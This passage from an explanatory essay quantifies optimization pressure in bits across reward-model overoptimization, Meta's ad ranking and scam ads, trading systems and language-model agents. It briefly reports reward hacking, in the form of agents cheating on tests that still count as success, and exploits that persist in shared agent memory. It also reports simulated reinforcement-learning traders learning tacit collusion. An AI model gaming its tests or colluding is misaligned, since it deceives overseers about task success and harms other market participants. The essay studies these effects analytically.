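Within a single setup, the pressure reading predicted damage well. The best-of-n formula still held at 60 times the number of candidates used to choose it. The reading was much less informative across setups, because the peak moved with factors that the reading doesn't measure.

The effect of the optimized model's size, for example, differed between experiments. Gao and colleagues found that gold ratings peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained policies for about 460 steps against judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories. Gold ratings peaked near the end of training for the two smallest policies, at around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. With judges that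 gave only a verdict, larger policies kept reaching higher gold ratings.

A proxy's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the peak either. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories, yet the verdict-only judges led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The proxy that produces the better policy can also change during training. A policy trained against a fine-tuned reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the original, less accurate judge was at 542.

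Developers can also move the peak on purpose. Aminian and colleagues found that their softened best-of-n reduces overoptimization, especially with a poor proxy. Another method is to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting point and the order of examples. They made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement, and used a 7-billion-parameter model for the gold scores.

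Best-of-n still overoptimized when it used the average of the five scores. When it used the lowest score, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the scores, it showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 candidates. Its final gold score was then up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. For reinforcement learning, the ensemble also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance.

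The best-of-n result is a particularly clean test of a common scale. Both methods used the same five reward models, one averaging their scores and the other taking the lowest. Both chose among the same number of candidates, so the standard formula gives 8.4 nats for each, but only one was past its peak gold score. Locating that peak required gold scores, and the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues likewise needs a sample of true scores before it can recommend a value of $n$.

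## Ad rankers: strong selection from a fixed menu

Nobody has a gold model for advertising. A platform can count clicks and conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser asked for), but evidence about what users and society want has to come from surveys, outside audits and leaked documents. Selection is easier to measure in ad rankers than in trading systems or language-model agents, because every request starts with a finite list of ads and ends with one of them in a slot.

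### One ad request

Ad rankers do some of their computation before a person opens the app. In the system that Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, one model processes thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases in advance and stores the result in compact form. This amortization lets a request draw on far more computation than could run within its time limit.

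When the person opens Instagram, a retrieval system called Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand. According to Meta (2024), it arranges the ads in a layered index and evaluates only the most relevant branches, so it doesn't have to score every ad. By late 2025, Andromeda also handled the early part of the ranking (PPC Land, *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*).

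Larger models then predict how the person will respond to each remaining ad. One of them, which Meta (2026) calls the Adaptive Ranking Model, has about a trillion parameters and returns its predictions in roughly a tenth of a second. It processes the person's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate ad. Meta uses its largest ads model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), to train hundreds of smaller models, which make the predictions for users in its place (Meta, 2025).

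The auction combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids. A simplified version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{bid} \times P(\text{result}) + \text{quality}.$$

Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 per purchase and the ranker estimates a 0.1% chance of a purchase. The first term is 2 cents. A mobile game bids 50 cents per click and has a 3% chance of a click, so its first term is 1.5 cents. If the two ads have equal quality, the shoe shop wins, although its purchase is 30 times less likely than the game's click. The proxy is therefore closer to the money an ad is expected to bring in than to a count of clicks. An advertiser can also win more slots by bidding more, even if the ranker's predictions are no better.

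### From 23 bits to a few hundredths

The table gives four illustrative estimates of how strongly this process selects when filling a single slot from a pool of ten million ads. The numbers behind them are assumptions, except for the pool size and the gain in conversions.

| Baseline | Measure of success | Bits per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Random eligible ad | Predicted score | 23.3 |
| Random relevant ad | Predicted score | 13.3 |
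| Random eligible ad | True value | 7.2 |
| Last year's ranker | Conversions | 0.04 |

The first figure is $\log_2 10^7$, the score for picking the best ad in the pool. With 50 million ads it would be 25.6 bits. If retrieval keeps 3,000 of the 10 million ads, that step accounts for 11.7 bits and choosing the best of the 3,000 accounts for the other 11.6, so the quick first stage contributes about half of the total.

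This assumes that retrieval never drops the best ad. Some good ads were evidently getting lost, because Andromeda raised recall, the share of relevant ads that retrieval finds, by 6%. But such losses hardly affect the score. If retrieval kept each of the top ads only half the time, the winner would on average be the second-best ad in the pool, and the score would fall by about 0.7 bits.

A bigger problem is that a random eligible ad is a very weak baseline. It may be in a language the person can't read, or so poor that nobody would click on it. Suppose 99.9% of the pool is unsuitable for one of these reasons. Discarding those ads accounts for 10 bits, and a crude filter could do most of it. Choosing the best of the remaining 10,000 adds 13.3 bits.

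The pool also grows for reasons unrelated to the ranker, and each losing ad added to it raises the winner's score. In one month of 2024, more than a million advertisers used Meta's generative AI tools to create over 15 million ads.

The third figure allows for errors in the predictions. According to Meta, clicks and conversions are very rare among the billions of daily interactions, so the models learn from a weak signal. Suppose that predicted and true values both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of ten million predictions is then about 5.3 standard deviations above the average, but the true value of that ad is on average only 2.65 standard deviations above, an effect called regressional Goodhart. A ranker with perfect predictions could do as well by choosing from about 150 random ads, so the third figure is $\log_2 150$, or about 7.2 bits.

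The last figure uses the previous ranker as the baseline. After launching the Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram in late 2025, Meta reported a 3% increase in conversions and a 5% increase in click-through rate among targeted users. An earlier pilot, apparently of the same model, raised conversions by just over 2%, according to PPC Land.

Suppose that 1% of the old ranker's ads lead to a conversion and 1.03% of the new ranker's do. For an outcome this rare, the chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, so the old ranker would need 1.03 tries per slot to match the new one. That makes the best-of-$n$ equivalent 1.03, or 0.04 bits. By the same measure, the gain in click-through is 0.07 bits. If we record only whether each ad led to a conversion, the KL divergence is much smaller, at less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

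The same ranker can measure 23 bits and 0.04 bits on the same day. The 0.04 figure is small because last year's ranker had already done nearly all of the selecting. It also doesn't measure how much the ads changed, since a new ranker could show everyone different ads and still raise conversions by only 3%.

### Pressure between requests

Meta retrains its large ads models continuously. Its *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM rose fourfold in 12 months. Meta found that its models' predictions improve in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no sign yet of levelling off. Returns therefore diminish, since each quadrupling yields roughly the same improvement as the one before. This work, together with other changes to the models, has raised conversions by a cumulative 6% on Instagram, or 0.08 bits, and 3% on Facebook.

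Small gains add up on this measure. If a company raised conversions by 5% every six months for ten years, the final ranker would get 2.65 times as many as the first, which is 1.4 bits. That is far below 23 bits, though it would greatly increase the company's revenue. The gains Meta has announced for different launches can't be multiplied together, because the cumulative figures may already include some of the others.

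A/B testing adds another kind of selection. Engineers who test 20 versions of a ranker and release the best one apply up to 4.3 bits of selection. These bits measure selection among versions of the software, so they can't be added to the 23 bits that measure selection among ads.

Advertisers drop ads that the system rarely shows and make more of the kind it shows often, so its selections affect which ads are on the menu the next month. They are also handing over decisions they used to make themselves. PPC Land's *Meta's AI automation draws skepticism from advertisers despite performance claims* describes their unease about losing control of targeting, creative work and placement. Specifying an audience limits the menu, and when an advertiser stops doing it, Meta's software optimizes the choice of audience too.

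### Scam ads and the limits of enforcement

Fraudsters adapt as well. The most detailed evidence comes from a November 2025 Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year, which is roughly an eighth of a cent per ad shown.

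Personalization contributed to the problem. According to the documents, users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to a person's interests. We would expect this from the score, since a purchase from a fake shop counts as a purchase in the training data unless somebody flags it. People who have fallen for one scam may also be more likely to respond to the next, in which case better predictions would help fraudsters find victims.

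Much of the damage, however, depended on which ads Meta allowed into the auction. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win a slot, an arrangement known as "penalty bids". Suppose a scam ad would have scored 5 cents in the simplified auction and the penalty halves its score. At 2.5 cents, it still beats the shoe shop. The penalty eliminates weaker scams but lets through those with the highest bids or the strongest predicted response. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the introduction of penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

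Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

He also said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Meta's internal plan was to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

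A second Reuters report, from December 2025, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some other restrictions, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

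Nothing in the report suggests that Meta ranked ads less aggressively during the crackdown, and the company announced Andromeda in the same half-year. The share of banned ads seems to have halved because the ranker had fewer of them to choose from. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and neither report compares the ranker with a weaker one, so these figures don't show how much harm a random choice from the same menu would have done.

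### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media feeds allow a better comparison, because researchers can measure the platform's ranking against a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The researchers left out advertisements, so the results concern engagement ranking in general. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

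On average, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than unranked ones. They rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than unranked ones. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

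A gain of 0.06 standard deviations is small. If ratings followed a bell curve, picking the better-rated of two random tweets would gain 0.56, about nine times as much. The comparison is rough because participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, but it suggests that very little of Twitter's selection went towards what people said they wanted.

Stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by stated preference, the feeds became less angry and partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization over up to three months.

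A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), gives a clue to the source of the mismatch. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They used a language model to label the posts in each person's feed with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, then compared these with the person's own values. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

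Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched much less closely, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply gains 0.05 points from the like and 0.135 from the reply. The explanation fits the data, but the researchers note that it still needs a causal test.

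If they are right, X could change what its feed promotes by changing one weight, without changing the ranker's score in bits. A ranker that picks the top post out of 1,000 scores 10 bits whether a reply counts as much as 27 likes or only one.

### What a ranker cannot do

However much computation goes into a request, the ranker can only choose one of the ads that other people have supplied. With ten million distinct ads, a ranker can score at most 23.3 bits on a slot. Better predictions can bring its choice closer to the best available ad. The ranker can't create extra slots, write to the person or spend their money. If it shows a scam, the victim still has to respond and the fraudster still has to carry out the theft.

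These limits apply only within a single request. Harm can build up over billions of ad slots, and the menu changes as advertisers learn which ads win. A company could also connect a ranker to language models that write ads. Meta plans to extend GEM to "agentic, insight-driven advertiser automation". A system that created an ad, chose its audience and then ranked it would no longer be selecting from a fixed menu, so the size of today's ad pool would no longer cap its score.

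## Trading systems: weak signals, many bets and opponents

A trading system is limited by how few of its possible orders are predictably better than the others, not by a list that other people supply, as an ad ranker is. Optimization happens in two layers. Researchers search past data for strategies that would have made money, and programs then turn the chosen strategies into orders.

The research layer can use a lot of compute. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) points out that analysts can now test millions or even billions of strategies on historical data, a procedure called backtesting. Software varies a strategy's settings until its simulated profit is as high as possible.

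The order-placing layer may do almost no searching, because the fastest programs react within microseconds. In ten microseconds, a processor core running at 3 gigahertz completes 30,000 cycles, enough to compare some numbers with thresholds but not to explore many alternatives. Meta's ranker takes about 10,000 times as long to return its predictions. Fast trading is therefore an extreme case of amortization, with nearly all the search finished before the market opens. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) notes that hedge funds often train their order-placing programs in simulated markets first. Recent experiments that give language models money to trade are an exception to this pattern.

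### Kelly's growth rate

Trading has its own measure in bits. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, each result gives the gambler one bit of information. The gambler stakes everything each time, doubling the money with each bet, and has $2^N$ times the original amount after $N$ bets.

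Now let the wire be right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p = 1-q$. Staking everything would eventually ruin the gambler, so Kelly had him stake a fraction $f$ of his wealth. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet is

$$G = q\log_2(1+f) + p\log_2(1-f).$$

This is largest when $f = q - p$. Substituting that fraction gives

$$G = 1 + p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q,$$

which is exactly the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Shannon had defined it.

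A trader who is right 51% of the time should therefore stake 2% of their wealth on each even bet, which gains them about 0.00029 bits per bet. This equals the KL divergence between a 51–49 forecast and even odds, but that divergence compares a forecast with the market's odds, not a new policy with an old one.

Over a million bets, the information adds up to about 289 bits. Someone guessing by coin toss has about a one in $10^{88.6}$ chance of calling at least 510,000 of a million results correctly, which is equivalent to 294 bits of selection. The two figures are close because, over many independent bets, the negative base-2 logarithm of that chance is approximately the number of bets times the KL divergence per bet.

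The arithmetic behind 289 doublings is correct, but it assumes that other people will accept bets of any size at unchanged odds. In practice, nobody's wealth doubles that many times. A trader who began with $1 million would need only 28 doublings, or fewer than 100,000 bets, to own about $270 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

Kelly wrote that the gambler must be able to reinvest his profits and vary his stakes. In his example, a gambler who can bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Large traders face a similar restriction when a market can't absorb bigger orders. If the trader with the 51% edge can stake at most $1,000 at a time, a million bets earn $20 each on average, or $20 million in total. Starting from $1 million, that profit amounts to 4.4 doublings from the same 289 bits.

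The restriction comes partly from the trader's own effect on prices. Suppose a share is worth $1 more than its current price, every 1,000 shares a trader buys raise the price by 10 cents, and the trader pays the final price for the whole order. The most profitable order is then 5,000 shares, which raises the price by 50 cents and earns $2,500. An order for 10,000 shares raises the price by the full dollar and earns nothing.

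Costs also break the link between information and growth. In the even bet, a winning $1 stake returns $2.00. If fees reduce this to $1.97, the best achievable growth rate for the trader with the 51% edge falls by about 94%. At $1.96, the trader shouldn't bet at all. In both cases, the signal carries as much information as before and the trader is just as skilled.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

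A weak edge is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose researchers backtest 1,000 independent strategies, none of which can predict prices. Each strategy's average profit will differ from zero by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of this difference. On average, the best of the 1,000 will show a profit about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

That is an impressive result by the usual standards. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With five years of data, 3.2 standard errors correspond to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.45, compared with a long-run figure of around 0.4 for the US stock market. Yet the strategy's expected future profit is zero before costs, and the researchers' roughly 10 bits of selection did not improve it. Testing a million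 such strategies would raise the apparent result to 4.9 standard errors, but the expected profit would still be zero.

Researchers call this backtest overfitting, and it is a case of regressional Goodhart in which the proxy is pure noise. Actual research presumably does better. If the strategies' true quality varies with a standard deviation 0.3 times the standard error, the winner of the backtest is about as good as the best of three or four strategies picked by true quality. In that case, a little under 2 of the 10 bits improve the strategy, and the rest select for luck.

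The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. In a simplified calculation, a single worthless strategy has about one chance in 4,300 of showing a result at least 3.5 standard errors above zero, but among 1,000 such strategies, the chance that at least one does is 21%. Harvey (2013) proposed a similar correction, which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio based on the number of tests the researchers ran.

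Both corrections require a full count of the tests, which outsiders rarely have. Bailey and López de Prado observe that researchers and investors tend to report only positive outcomes, so an investor who sees one excellent backtest can't tell how many strategies its designer tried. Even a full count would overstate the selection if many of the strategies were small variations on one another, because their results would be correlated.

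More data makes a real edge easier to detect, but it can take a long time to accumulate. A trader with a true 51% chance of winning each even bet needs about 26,000 bets before their record looks as good as that of the luckiest of 1,000 coin-tossers. At one bet per trading day, that takes 104 years. At 1,000 bets a day it takes just over a month, which is one reason fast trading is easier to evaluate than slow investing. Two systems with the same edge but different betting rates can therefore look very different to anyone estimating their optimization pressure from results.

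### Rivals change the baseline

An edge also tends to shrink once people use it. Kelly noticed that when a bookmaker's odds are too generous, extra betting lowers them, and suggested the same probably happens in stock market speculation. If competition cuts a trader's accuracy from 51% to 50.5%, the edge halves, but the information per bet falls by three-quarters.

The effect can be much larger when rivals have the same information. In the earlier example, one trader who knew that the share was a dollar too cheap could earn $2,500. If ten traders know it and each places the best order given what the others do, each buys about 909 shares and earns $83. A trader who ignored the others and still bought 5,000 shares would lose nearly $1,600, because the combined orders would push the price above the share's value.

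This trader's program hasn't changed, so its KL divergence from its predecessor is zero, but its rank among possible results has fallen sharply. An analyst who measures a trading system by its results therefore has to specify the opponents as part of the baseline, and at least two ways of doing so are defensible. The analyst can hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, as a backtest does implicitly, because historical prices can't react to new orders. The analyst can also let rivals respond, which is more realistic but requires a model of how they would.

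Some of the pressure in trading also goes towards keeping up with competitors. Speed in fast markets, like compute in Hex, helps only against opponents who have less of it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. They found that high-frequency traders were much more likely than market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. The profit comes from acting a few milliseconds before somebody else. If everyone became faster by the same proportion, the industry would have spent a lot of money on equipment without changing whose orders arrive first.

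### Two accidents with little search

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini. According to a report by two US regulators, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The rule used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, but the proxy failed that afternoon. High-frequency traders began passing the same contracts quickly among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their holdings by only about 200, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their trades raised the volume, and with it the rate at which the program was set to sell, but added almost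 no lasting demand.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By the end of the fall, outstanding buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4%. Meanwhile the disruption spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

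Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling their own holdings into the remaining buy orders. The selling program followed one rule, without making forecasts or comparing alternatives. The rule became dangerous because the order made the biggest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, and because other programs reacted to it.

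Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error to an update of the router that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

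The old function was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once they had filled it. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, so the server kept sending orders after the customers already had their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

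Knight's result scores close to zero bits of selection when outcomes are ranked by profit, since practically any baseline would have done at least as well. However, the server was fast and had access to the market and no effective limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could stop the orders. According to SEC (2013), 97 automated emails had also pointed to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

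These accidents show that a system can cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage with almost no search, so a low score on any of these measures gives little assurance of safety. They don't show that strong optimization in trading is harmless.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Dou and colleagues studied a harm that does come from optimization. Their simulated traders are given an asset's true value and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to buy or sell. The traders cannot communicate with each other, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

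In the example of the underpriced share, suppose two traders know that the price is a dollar too low. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares and earns about $1,111. If they cooperate and buy only 2,500 each, each earns $1,250, or 12.5% more. But either one could then earn $1,406 by buying 3,750 instead, which would cut the other's profit to about $938. Cooperation is therefore stable only if something deters both traders from buying more.

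In the simulations, each trading program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size under each combination of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program moves the relevant entry 1% of the way towards the profit from that trade plus a discounted estimate of future profits. It usually chooses the order with the highest entry, but it also picks orders at random, often at first and less and less as training continues.

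When prices contain little random noise, the traders learn to punish. They hold back as long as the last price suggests that everyone else did too. After a large unexpected price movement, they trade aggressively for about two periods, then hold back again. Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the market with orders of different sizes. A tiny disturbance had no effect on average, while three larger ones, from about 2.5% to 15% of a trader's usual order, set off punishments of similar strength. When the researchers hid the last price from the traders, the extra profit disappeared.

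With two traders and little noise, profits rose about 75% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This was an increase of only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel has little to gain, as in the example.

In noisy markets the trading programs also learn to trade less aggressively, but for a different reason. When an aggressive order makes a large loss through bad luck, the program gives that order a low value and stops using it, so it never corrects the estimate. Good luck doesn't cause the same lasting error, because the program repeats orders that seem profitable and corrects its estimates of them. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive orders that would have been individually profitable, and all of them earn more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

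More noise makes each trader worse at finding its own best order, yet it raises the group's profits. An analyst who looked only at profit would wrongly conclude that the traders had become better optimizers. This is a problem for any measure based on the proxy score.

Under both mechanisms, when there was more collusion, prices contained less information and it was harder to trade without moving the price. The traders' owners would have no reason to object, because they get more of what they wanted. The harm falls on everyone else in the market, so comparing the proxy with the owner's true objective would miss it.

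In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. The distinction matters for the law, which looks for evidence of agreement, but it doesn't change the effect on prices. A more serious doubt is whether the result carries over to real markets. The extra profit shrinks as the number of informed traders grows, and the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, the shortest would take about 230 days without a break and the longest nearly 1,600 years. Firms could train their programs in simulators, but the programs would then face opponents that weren't in the simulation.

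### What central banks are watching

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out its concerns about AI, including its greater use in financial markets. A year later, the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

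According to the same record, a small number of hedge funds use large amounts of borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, which is a danger even without new AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, some of them sold positions they had in common, and hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds fell by 21%, or £19 billion. The market absorbed the sales, although they added to the rise in bond yields.

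A scale that rates one system at a time can't measure this sort of crowding. If ten funds each sell £1 billion of the same bond at once, the market must absorb £10 billion, but each fund's edge, KL divergence and compute are the same as if it had sold alone. Learning algorithms could make such crowding more common if firms train them on the same data for the same objective. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the Bank is working with authorities abroad on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd in this way. The work could also explore whether agents would herd less if their objectives took account of public policy.

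## Language-model agents: long sequences of open-ended actions

A trading program chooses little more than an asset, a price and a quantity, while a language-model agent composes each action one token at a time. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token strings. Picking out one of them takes 166 bits, compared with 23.3 bits for picking one ad out of ten million. But nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so the number of possible strings is a poor guide to how hard an agent optimizes.

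Training changes the probabilities of these strings in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. If this leaves it with about 1 nat of uncertainty per token, it is about 10.5 nats per token away from random typing, or roughly a million nats over 100,000 tokens. Hardly any of that is pressure towards the agent's task, so the pretrained model is a sensible base policy. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

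More optimization pressure comes after training. An agent can reason before it acts, run a test, and revise or restart a failed attempt. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of passing a reliable test, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one pass. Developers also choose which version to release. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and Wahi points out that an exploit stored in shared memory can carry over to later tasks without changing the model's weights.

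### Nine bits for a better success rate

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half of the time. It completes the task once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about once in a million. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to one half. Merging all attempts into "success" and "failure" can only lower the KL divergence, so the trained agent must be at least this far from the base policy:

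$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{2^{-20}} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1-2^{-20}} \approx 9.5 - 0.5 = 9 \text{ bits}.$$

The minimum of 9 bits is 6.2 nats. An agent reaches this minimum only if it succeeds in exactly the ways the base model occasionally did, and fails in the ways the base model failed. An agent that improves equally at every step moves further from the base model. It gets each step right 96.6% of the time, which takes 0.79 bits per step, or 15.7 bits in total. Raising the success rate from one half to certainty would increase the minimum from 9 bits to 20.

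The standard formula gives best-of-1,400 sampling a KL divergence of 9 bits. But only about one in 750 batches of 1,400 attempts by the base model would include a success. A success rate of one half requires about 727,000 attempts and a checker that recognizes a successful one. The formula fails here because a pass/fail checker produces so many ties.

### A thousand nats for a small drift

The second estimate starts from the tokens. Over a whole task, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token:

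$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has read and written before token $t$. Replies from the computer or from websites add nothing to the sum, provided that they depend on the agent's actions in the same way under both policies. Their probabilities then cancel out of the ratio.

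Suppose the trained agent differs from the base model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a small change that would turn an even choice between two words into about 57–43. OpenAI reported 10 nats for tasks such as summarization, which would be 0.2 nats per token for a 50-token summary. But an agent that writes 100,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each ends up 1,000 nats from its base policy. That is 1,443 bits, or 160 times the first estimate. The best-of-$n$ equivalent is around $e^{1000}$ candidates, a number with 435 digits. Nobody searched through anywhere near that many candidates, so the figure doesn't measure effort.

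Both estimates can be true of the same agent. At least 9 bits of the total concern whether it succeeds, and up to 1,434 concern how it succeeds or fails. Much of the second part may be style. For example, a programmer can often write the same instruction with single or double quotation marks. If the agent makes one such choice every 69 tokens, with both options equally likely before training, and training makes it always choose the same one, those choices alone account for all 1,000 nats without changing how the programs run. The second part also includes the difference between solving a task and cheating on its tests, since both count as success. The KL divergence alone can't distinguish that difference from a change in punctuation.

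Multiplying a drift measured on short answers by the length of a long task may also give a figure that is much too high. Suppose the base model picks single or double quotation marks at random and then keeps to that choice for the rest of the file. A model that always starts with double ones differs from it by only one bit, however long the file is, because the two models agree after the first choice.

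Swapping parts of the trained agent for the original can show which changes matter. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, did this with agents that answer questions by searching. Reinforcement learning had raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by up to 32 percentage points. The trained and untrained versions worked on each question together, dividing up four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tried all 16 ways of assigning the roles and averaged each role's contribution. Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, reasoning accounted for less of the gain and answer extraction for more.

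Converting a 32-percentage-point gain into bits requires knowing the starting point. Going from 10% to 42% takes at least 0.5 bits, while going from 0.1% to 32.1% takes at least 2.3 bits.

### At most one bit per episode

The information that a developer feeds into training can also be measured in bits. An episode is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. If the only reward is pass or fail, it conveys at most one bit per episode, and a full bit only when both results are equally likely. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. For the task that the base model completes once in $2^{20}$ attempts, it is about one fifty-thousandth of a bit, because nearly every episode ends in the expected failure. A million such episodes yield about 20 bits, most of them from the rare success.

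Partial credit helps here, just as digit-by-digit feedback helped in the search for a binary string. If the developer can mark each of the 20 steps separately, a single episode yields 20 bits.

The number of reward bits doesn't limit how far the policy moves. A single reward can push the model towards a habit that appears in every later file, and random noise in training moves the policy without adding any information about the task. An agent also gets information from sources such as error messages and pages of documentation, each of which can contain thousands of bits, and training can reinforce actions that used this information well. Ten million pass/fail episodes convey at most 10 million bits of reward, or 1.25 megabytes. This is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, so reinforcement learning plausibly draws mostly on abilities the model already has.

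### New abilities or old ones

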